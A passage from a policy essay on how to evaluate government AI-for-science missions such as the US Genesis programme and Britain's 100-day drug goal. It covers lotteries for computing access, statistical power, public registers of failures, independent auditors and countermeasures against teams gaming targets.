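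An agency can create better evidence by giving laboratories access to a tool in stages and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased releases an underused opportunity, because companies often cannot serve everyone at once anyway. The order must not depend on which laboratories are most eager or best prepared, or the comparison will have the same weakness as matching.

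### Drawing lots for scarce computing

The simplest way to settle the order is to draw lots. Some research funders already do so, mainly to save reviewers' time, reduce bias or give unusual ideas a chance. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers judge to meet the criteria. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began a trial in 2017 in which a jury chose some projects and the foundation drew others by lot. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers cannot rank one proposal above another, and the British Academy began a similar trial for small grants in 2022.

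The clearest results are on whether scientists accept lotteries. In a 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, Liu and colleagues found that 63% supported the lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. The British Academy reported a wider range of applicants after it introduced a lottery, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the lottery was the cause. There is little evidence on whether winners went on to do better science than losers. Most of these schemes are small, and none allocated computing time.

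To see what such a lottery could reveal, take 200 proposals that reviewers consider about equally good. The funder draws 100 of them for access to AI computing, and the other 100 teams go ahead without it. Two years later an outside panel records whether each project has produced a result that another laboratory has confirmed. The smallest difference that the evaluator has a good chance of detecting is roughly

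2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of projects in each group and p is the average of the two groups' success rates. The 2.8 is the usual statistical choice. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference.

| Success rate without AI access | Rate with access needed for a good chance of detection |
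|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 10% |

If half of the projects would succeed anyway, AI would have to raise the success rate by about 19 percentage points for this lottery to detect the effect reliably. An improvement from 50% to 60% would be valuable, but the lottery would probably miss it. The formula also explains why the biology trial by Hong and colleagues would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had roughly tripled the completion rate.

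A comparison with 100 projects in each group would be very unlikely to detect an effect on rare breakthroughs. If one project in 100 normally produces a breakthrough and AI doubles the rate, the evaluator should expect two in the AI group and one in the other. About four times in ten, the AI group would have no more breakthroughs than the other group. Detecting the doubling reliably would take about 2,300 projects in each group, and Genesis had 297 in total in its first year. A funder can learn more by measuring something that every project has, such as the time taken to reach a fixed milestone, or by combining several yearly lotteries.

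If losing teams buy AI elsewhere, the measured effect shrinks. If 30% of them do, and gain as much from it as the winners, a true effect of 20 points will look like 14. The evaluator would then need about twice as many projects to detect it.

Some scientists will object that a lottery is unfair to the better proposal. The objection is strong when reviewers can tell which proposal is better, but weak when the proposals are so close that a different panel would have reversed the order. Computing is scarce, so someone has to go without it in any case. A funder could give computing directly to the clearly outstanding proposals and draw lots only among the rest, but the evaluation's results would then not apply to the outstanding ones.

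A better reason for caution is that, if there is enough computing for everyone, making half the teams wait slows useful work for the sake of a measurement. The economists' trial limits the delay by giving the comparison group the special tool after 12 months. But the trial runs for 24 months, so only the first half offers a clean comparison, and few discoveries mature within a year. AI also changes so fast that scientists may have stopped using the tools by the time a two-year trial ends.

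Spillovers can bias the result in either direction. If winners share their methods or data with the losing teams, the comparison understates what the AI added. Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that the Department of Energy's small-business awards can prompt other firms to innovate, and Santoleri and colleagues found that European grants encouraged people to start new firms. But if winners hire staff away from the losing teams, or publish the same discovery first, the comparison overstates what the AI added overall.

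Funders can reduce spillovers by randomly assigning AI access to whole laboratories instead of single projects, since most sharing happens within laboratories. This makes the estimate of AI's effect less precise, because projects in one laboratory tend to succeed or fail together. With 40 laboratories of five projects each, and a moderate correlation of 0.25 between projects in the same laboratory, the 200 projects would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. AI would then have to raise a 50% success rate to about 77%, instead of 69%, for the evaluation to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

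## How should an AI-for-science mission be evaluated?

Lotteries can help a government find out what AI added, but a mission also needs goals that outsiders can check and someone they trust to do the checking. No government has yet tried all the measures below together in an AI-for-science programme. The evidence for them comes from elsewhere, mainly medicine, aviation, public works and the English health service, so it's unclear how well they would work in combination.

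### Fewer goals, fixed in writing

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends fewer challenges than the original 26 and a measurable outcome for each. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It suggests that the Department of Energy ask, for example, whether it wants to cut electricity costs and by how much. The department has since expanded its list to 33 challenges.

Fewer goals would also make the mission easier to evaluate. The Department of Energy counts 297 first-year projects, or about nine for each challenge, which is too few to tell skill from luck. With five goals, there would be about 59 projects for each. But different national laboratories work on different challenges, so IFP expects members of Congress to resist any cut that hurts their own states. It suggests letting existing grants continue and every laboratory compete for the remaining goals.

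A goal with a number in it can still be vague. By IFP's summary, the electricity grid challenge aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability. The top of that range is five times the bottom, and the summary doesn't specify which decisions count. Electricity could also become 15% dearer because of demand from data centres, even if AI had saved 10%. A version that an outsider could check might read:

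> The evaluator picks 30 requests from 2025 records, each to connect a power plant to the grid. By December 2030, the median time from a complete request to a decision falls to one twentieth of the 2025 median for comparable requests. Engineers reverse no more decisions than they did in 2025.

The last sentence guards against output distortion, since the easiest way to decide faster is to decide carelessly. The date matters too; according to Zhang, Gil's four measures of success had no timeframe.

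The department already knows how to set a baseline and keep to it. Its exascale project recorded each program's speed before the new computers arrived, and the 1997 definition of ignition still applied in 2022. For Genesis, the department should record now how long tasks took in 2025, before the staff who kept the records move on.

Fixed goals may become obsolete in a field that changes every few months. The department should be free to drop one, as long as it keeps the old wording public and reports the last result against it. A reader in 2035 could then judge whether the department dropped the goal because it had become pointless or because the work was going badly.

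### A public register that includes failures

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of heart disease treatments published before and after 2000, when public registration of trials began. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Better standard treatment may explain part of the fall, because it leaves new drugs less room to show a benefit. But when researchers have publicly named their main outcome in advance, others can also see if they switch to a more flattering one.

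A Genesis register would need 297 entries so far. Each could give the project's aim, baseline, source of funding, number of attempts and result. A project with no result by its deadline would stay on the list as unfinished. The funding details would help settle the argument about the "Genesis tax". Some of the mission's work concerns nuclear weapons and can't be public, but the register could still give the number of such projects, and the department could brief members of Congress in private. IFP suggests classified briefings for the national security goals.

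The British government has adopted parts of this idea. DSIT (2025), the UK's science department, has promised to list all its evaluations on a government registry, which makes an unwelcome one harder to hide. The registry doesn't cover the projects themselves. The government also plans three to five pilot schemes to collect "dark data", including the results of failed experiments. Its motive is scientific, because an AI model trained only on compounds that chemists managed to make can't easily learn which attempts will fail. A team that records its failures would therefore help the mission's models as well as its evaluators.

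### An evaluator with its own money and data

Bevan and Hood noted that independent bodies can discourage cheating by those who set targets as well as those who must meet them. They thought the English health inspectorates could add little credibility because most had only limited independence. GAO, the federal auditor, is more independent because Congress funds it and its head serves a single 15-year term. It already publishes regular assessments of NASA's largest projects and of major weapons programmes, and Congress could ask it to do the same for Genesis. GAO would need outside scientists to judge the research.

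DSIT expects evaluation to cost roughly 1–10% of a programme's budget. For the £137 million behind the British strategy, that would be about £1.4 million to £13.7 million. Programmes with budgets above £40 million must have a steering group to challenge the evaluation from outside. These rules are sensible, but the department that runs the programme also commissions and pays the evaluator. A contract that let the evaluator publish without the department's approval would reduce this conflict of interest.

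Funding an evaluation isn't enough if the programme chooses what the evaluator sees. AI projects are easier to check than most research because computers log what they run. The British strategy offers mission teams up to 1.4 million hours of processor time over two weeks, about 80% of the supercomputing capacity. An evaluator with direct access to the logs could see whether a team's one reported success came from three runs or three hundred. The logs wouldn't cover lab experiments or computing that a team bought elsewhere.

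Congress has so far asked mostly about money. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee told the Department of Energy to keep Genesis work in line with the original purpose of the programmes that pay for it, according to Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*. The committee also wants timely factual information, and said that nobody should interfere with its communication with funding recipients or penalise them for it. This protection could be important because a scientist could tell the committee if their failed project had been left out of a progress report.

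IFP would go further and have appropriators request progress reports on concrete outcomes. Congress has some leverage, since Gil has spent months asking for more money, Wilkinson reports. The proposed GENESIS Act (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give Trump's executive order the force of law but do nothing more, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 6360 (119th) Bill Overview*. The annual report would therefore still go only to the President. One sentence added to the bill could send the report to Congress and require the department to publish it.

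### Figures for learning and figures for budgets

Managers need to hear bad news early, but people are slow to give it to someone who controls their money. American aviation deals with a similar problem by having one agency collect reports of mistakes and another enforce the rules. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

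Genesis has not made this separation. Gil meets the directors of the 17 national laboratories every week to discuss progress, according to FedScoop. FedScoop also reported that the department was still identifying its measures of success while it recruited a management team. Weekly meetings are a good way to spot problems, but a director who admits there that an AI model doesn't work is telling the official who leads the mission. A small unit with no say over awards could collect such reports and share the lessons without names.

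The measures Gil proposed, such as the size of datasets and the adoption of models, would suit that unit well. They are what Bevan and Hood call "tin openers", measures that prompt further questions. A sudden drop in the use of a model, for example, is a good reason to ask scientists what went wrong. Some of the British measures would also suit the unit. Kendall (2025), the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the measures for research programmes could include patents, publications and citations, along with private investment, productivity and jobs. Publications and citations are useful for understanding a field, but the Australian and Italian cases show that they can become misleading once money or careers depend on them.

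Britain also has the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research works and is run jointly by DSIT and the country's main public research funder. The unit has funded 18 early-career fellows to study how AI is changing science, and it plans a national survey of how researchers use AI. Researchers are likely to answer more frankly if no laboratory's grant depends on their answers.

### Measures that nobody can predict

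Bevan and Hood argue that complete advance knowledge of the targets and how they are measured "almost invites" gaming. They propose making the process public but disclosing the specific rules only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the cameras' locations but not which ones are switched on or what speed sets them off.

The example of the laboratory dividing 100 hours between proposing and checking materials shows why this could work. A reward of 80 points for every hour of proposing cut the value of its work from 2,500 to 900. If the funder instead tosses a coin at the end of the year and awards 80 points an hour for whichever task comes up, an hour of either task is worth 40 points on average, so the laboratory gains nothing by neglecting its checks. It goes back to the even split, and the value returns to 2,500.

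This works only if the funder can measure the checking when it tries to, and if the laboratory cares about its average reward. It also saves money, because the funder measures only one of the tasks. A real programme could publish a list of 20 measures, including expensive ones such as the share of results that another laboratory can repeat. After the year ended, it could draw four of them at random in public, so each measure would have a one in five chance of counting.

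### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a team gains 1 by inflating a result that nobody checks, and loses 4 if an auditor catches it. If auditors check a share *p* of all reports at random and always spot inflation, the team's expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

This is negative once *p* is above one fifth, so auditors must check more than 20% of reports to make cheating a losing bet. In general, the share must exceed

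gain / (d × (gain + loss)),

where *d* is the chance that an audit detects the inflation. The table applies this to the 297 Genesis projects, assuming one report each.

| Loss when caught (gain = 1) | Audits needed if they always detect | Audits needed if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 (over 50%) | No number is enough |
| 4 | 60 (over 20%) | 119 (over 40%) |
| 9 | 30 (over 10%) | 60 (over 20%) |

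Better detection can therefore replace a lot of auditing. Sixty audits of 100 hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

The loss has to be large compared with the gain from inflating a report, and this can be hard to arrange. A second-phase Genesis award is worth roughly $10 million. If an inflated report raised a team's chance of winning one by 10 percentage points, the inflation would be worth $1 million. Making the team repay its first award of $750,000 would be a loss of only 0.75 times that gain, so auditors would have to check more than 57% of reports to deter inflation. The department could avoid this by auditing every finalist before it makes the large awards and auditing a random sample of the other teams. It has made only 12 such awards so far, so the extra work would be small.

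The penalty should be for concealment, not error. A team that could lose its grant over an honest mistake would have a reason to stop keeping detailed records. The arithmetic also assumes that people weigh the odds, but some who inflate results have persuaded themselves that the results are right.

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from Indonesia, where the economist Benjamin Olken studied village road projects. The government told some villages that their projects would certainly be audited, while the others kept the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had cost. The certainty of an audit cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, though a good deal still did. Laboratories differ from road projects, so the effect on scientific reports could be larger or smaller.

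Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts in the English health service found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood also describe an earlier inquiry that found nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood want a permanent body to fill this "audit hole", modelled on the "Office of Performance Data" proposed by the American scholar Robert Behn.

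Bevan and Hood also recommend visiting in person, sometimes unannounced. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff during a visit. In Bristol, where too many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, staff were distressed by what was happening, and Bevan and Hood think a visit might have uncovered the problem when statistics alone would not. A visitor to an automated laboratory could ask a technician how often someone has to step in when the robots fail. Bevan and Hood expect their remedies to reduce gaming, but they do not expect any of them to remove it completely.

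### Judging and protecting research without targets

Some research can't have a sensible target, such as the Genesis challenge on the basic laws of physics. The best available way to evaluate it is still to have experts read the work, as the National Academies advised in 1999. The main risk is that the programme chooses what the experts read. A panel could ask for ten results that the programme considers its best and ten that the evaluator draws at random from the register. A wide gap in quality between the two sets would show that the programme's choices don't represent the rest of its work.

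A national laboratory, a company, or a university or other non-profit body can lead a second-phase team. IFP also wants the department to use such reviews to compare how these arrangements worked out after the awards end. With so few awards, the comparison would be more useful for generating ideas than for ranking the arrangements.

Exploratory research needs protection from targets as well as budget cuts. IFP warns the department not to put "all of its chips" into Genesis, and partly credits the department's small, early investments for advances such as CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold. It adds that some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs. In Britain, Kendall's letter explicitly separates over £14 billion for curiosity-driven research through the main public funder from £8 billion for government priorities and £7 billion to help innovative companies start and grow.

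A separate budget for curiosity-driven research is useful only if officials don't relabel other projects to fit it. A minister could call a priority project curiosity-driven and meet both commitments with the same money. The public register could expose this if it recorded each project's category when the project began. The House committee's rule about original purposes similarly ties money to what lawmakers thought they were funding.

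### A worked design for drugs in 100 days

A fair test of Britain's 100-day drug mission needs a defined start, a defined end and a threshold for success, but the strategy gives none of these. The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, was still quoting the mission's original wording in July 2026, in *Why cross-sector collaboration in AI is the key to unlocking new medicines*.

The choice of starting point matters most. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of drug discovery usually takes. The table uses their figures to show what 100 days would mean.

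| Clock starts when the team has | Usual time to the first human trial | Cut needed to reach 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen a protein for the drug to act on | 5.5 years | 20-fold |
| Found a first molecule that acts on it | 4.5 years | 16-fold |
| Settled on a promising family of molecules | 3 years | 11-fold |
| Chosen the final molecule | 1 year | Under 4-fold |

The first row is the best place to start, because the strategy's examples of what AI could do include finding new targets and designing molecules. The evaluator should announce the protein and start the clock at that moment. This also fits the mission's purpose, since the strategy aims to have these abilities ready for a new epidemic, which could come at any time. Teams could build general tools beforehand, as mRNA researchers had done before Covid-19, but they couldn't work on the particular protein until it was announced.

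A drug should count as trial-ready on the day the team submits a complete application for a first human trial to the UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It should count only if the MHRA later authorises the trial without asking for new laboratory or animal studies. Using the submission date keeps the regulator's workload from affecting the score, and requiring authorisation deters teams from submitting half-finished applications.

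The medicines regulator, the MHRA, may change its standards before 2030. Partly to support this mission, it is setting up a "sandbox", a supervised trial of up to five AI-driven approaches to developing medicines. If the MHRA comes to accept computer predictions in place of some animal studies, drugs will reach the mission's endpoint sooner, and the change may be well justified. The evaluator should therefore record which studies each application relied on, so that readers can tell whether progress was faster because of quicker design or lighter requirements.

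The passing mark could be a trial-ready drug for at least five of ten proteins. If one success were enough, a system that worked one time in five would pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With a mark of five, the same system would pass about 3% of the time, while one that worked seven times in ten would pass 95% of the time. Testing five proteins with a mark of three would be cheaper, but the weaker system would pass 6% of the time and the stronger one 84%.

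The table lists the likely ways to game the mission. The costs are rough estimates for illustration.

| Way to game it | Countermeasure | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose easy targets, or copy an existing drug | Outside pharmacologists write a secret list of 40 proteins, none with an approved drug, and grade their difficulty. The evaluator draws ten. | £0.2m | List ready by December 2028; draw on 4 March 2030 |
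| Start the clock late | The clock starts at the draw. For projects that teams choose themselves, it starts at the earliest dated record of work on the protein. Auditors compare laboratory notebooks, purchases and supercomputer logs. | £0.6m | Random audits every year from 2027 |
| Drop failures | Teams register every project before work starts. A project with no application by day 100 counts as a miss. | £0.8m | Register opens in April 2027 |
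| Submit an unfinished application | A drug counts only if the regulator authorises the trial without new studies. | £0.1m | Decisions by December 2030 |
| Compare with an unusually slow past | The evaluator collects dates from about 30 earlier drug projects, some of them already using AI, and publishes the baseline. | £0.5m | December 2027 |
| Rush out drugs that are unlikely to help patients | The evaluator follows every drug through its first human trial and publishes what happened. | £0.3m | Reports in 2031 and 2033 |

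A staff of four for four years would add about £1.9 million, bringing the total to £4.4 million, or 3.2% of the £137 million behind the whole strategy. If the drug mission received £60 million of this, the share would be about 7%, still within DSIT's usual range. The ten drugs would cost far more, perhaps several million pounds each for animal studies and manufacture, but making them is already part of the mission's work.

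The teams would have to submit by 12 June 2030, which leaves the rest of the year for the regulator's decisions. An exact date is needed because "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. A rehearsal with two proteins in 2028 would show whether the rules work. On the day the list of proteins is ready, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would expose any later change without revealing the proteins.

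Two further measurements would make the result more useful. The mission also promises to help deploy treatments faster, so the evaluator should record when the first patient receives each drug. DBT's *Life Sciences*, an update from the UK's business department, reports that the average time to set up a clinical trial has fallen from 169 days to 122. At that pace, a drug that was ready on day 100 might not reach a patient until about day 222, unless the team had started preparing the trial earlier. To find out what AI added, the government could pay a contract laboratory to work on three of the ten proteins using 2025 methods. This would probably cost more than all the other checks combined, and would be worthwhile only if ministers planned to expand the programme based on the result.

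### Cost, caution and capture

Finding people to do these checks would be harder than paying for them. One per cent of the more than $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to Genesis would be over $50 million, enough to pay for 60 careful audits many times over. But the Department of Energy has lost advisers and independent assessors, and someone would have to recruit replacements who understand both AI and a field such as reactor physics.

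People who believe, as Gil put it, that "every week matters" can fairly object to delay. Most of the checks needn't cause any, because a register entry takes an hour or two to fill in and random audits happen after a report is submitted. Recording a baseline does take time at the start, as does auditing finalists before large awards. A few weeks' delay matters little for a ten-year goal, but it could do serious harm in an epidemic, when the government would be right to skip the finalists' audits and check afterwards.

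A stronger objection is that fixed goals may make scientists timid. A team that must state its endpoint in advance can choose one it is sure to reach. To discourage this, a funder could ask each team to estimate its chance of success when it registers, and ask outside experts to estimate it too. Ten projects with a 20% chance each should produce about two successes. A programme that reported nine would have either succeeded against long odds or chosen easier work than it claimed, and a reviewer could use the register to help decide which. Funders must also keep supporting teams that took a real risk and failed honestly, or teams will soon become as cautious in their estimates as in their choice of projects.

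Undisclosed measures seem to conflict with public accountability, because voters can't hold a minister to a standard they haven't seen. Bevan and Hood compare their proposal to a lottery, where everyone can know the rules without knowing the numbers in advance. The main goals should always be public, and only the side measures should be drawn at random. The programme should publish the full list of possible measures before the year starts, and the draw and the results after it ends. A team that lost money could then check whether officials had followed the procedure.

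Evaluators may lose their independence. In a specialised field, the people who can judge a project often hope for a grant from the same programme or a job at the company that supplied the AI. Long fixed terms, budgets set in advance and rules on conflicts of interest help, but publishing the underlying data may help most, because rivals can then redo the analysis. An evaluator could also pay a second team to repeat one in ten of its judgements without seeing the original verdicts.

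Evaluators also have their own indicators. GAO publishes an estimate of how much money its work saves the government for every dollar it costs. An auditor judged that way has more reason to look for waste that is easy to price than to spend a year finding out whether a research programme chose the wrong problems.
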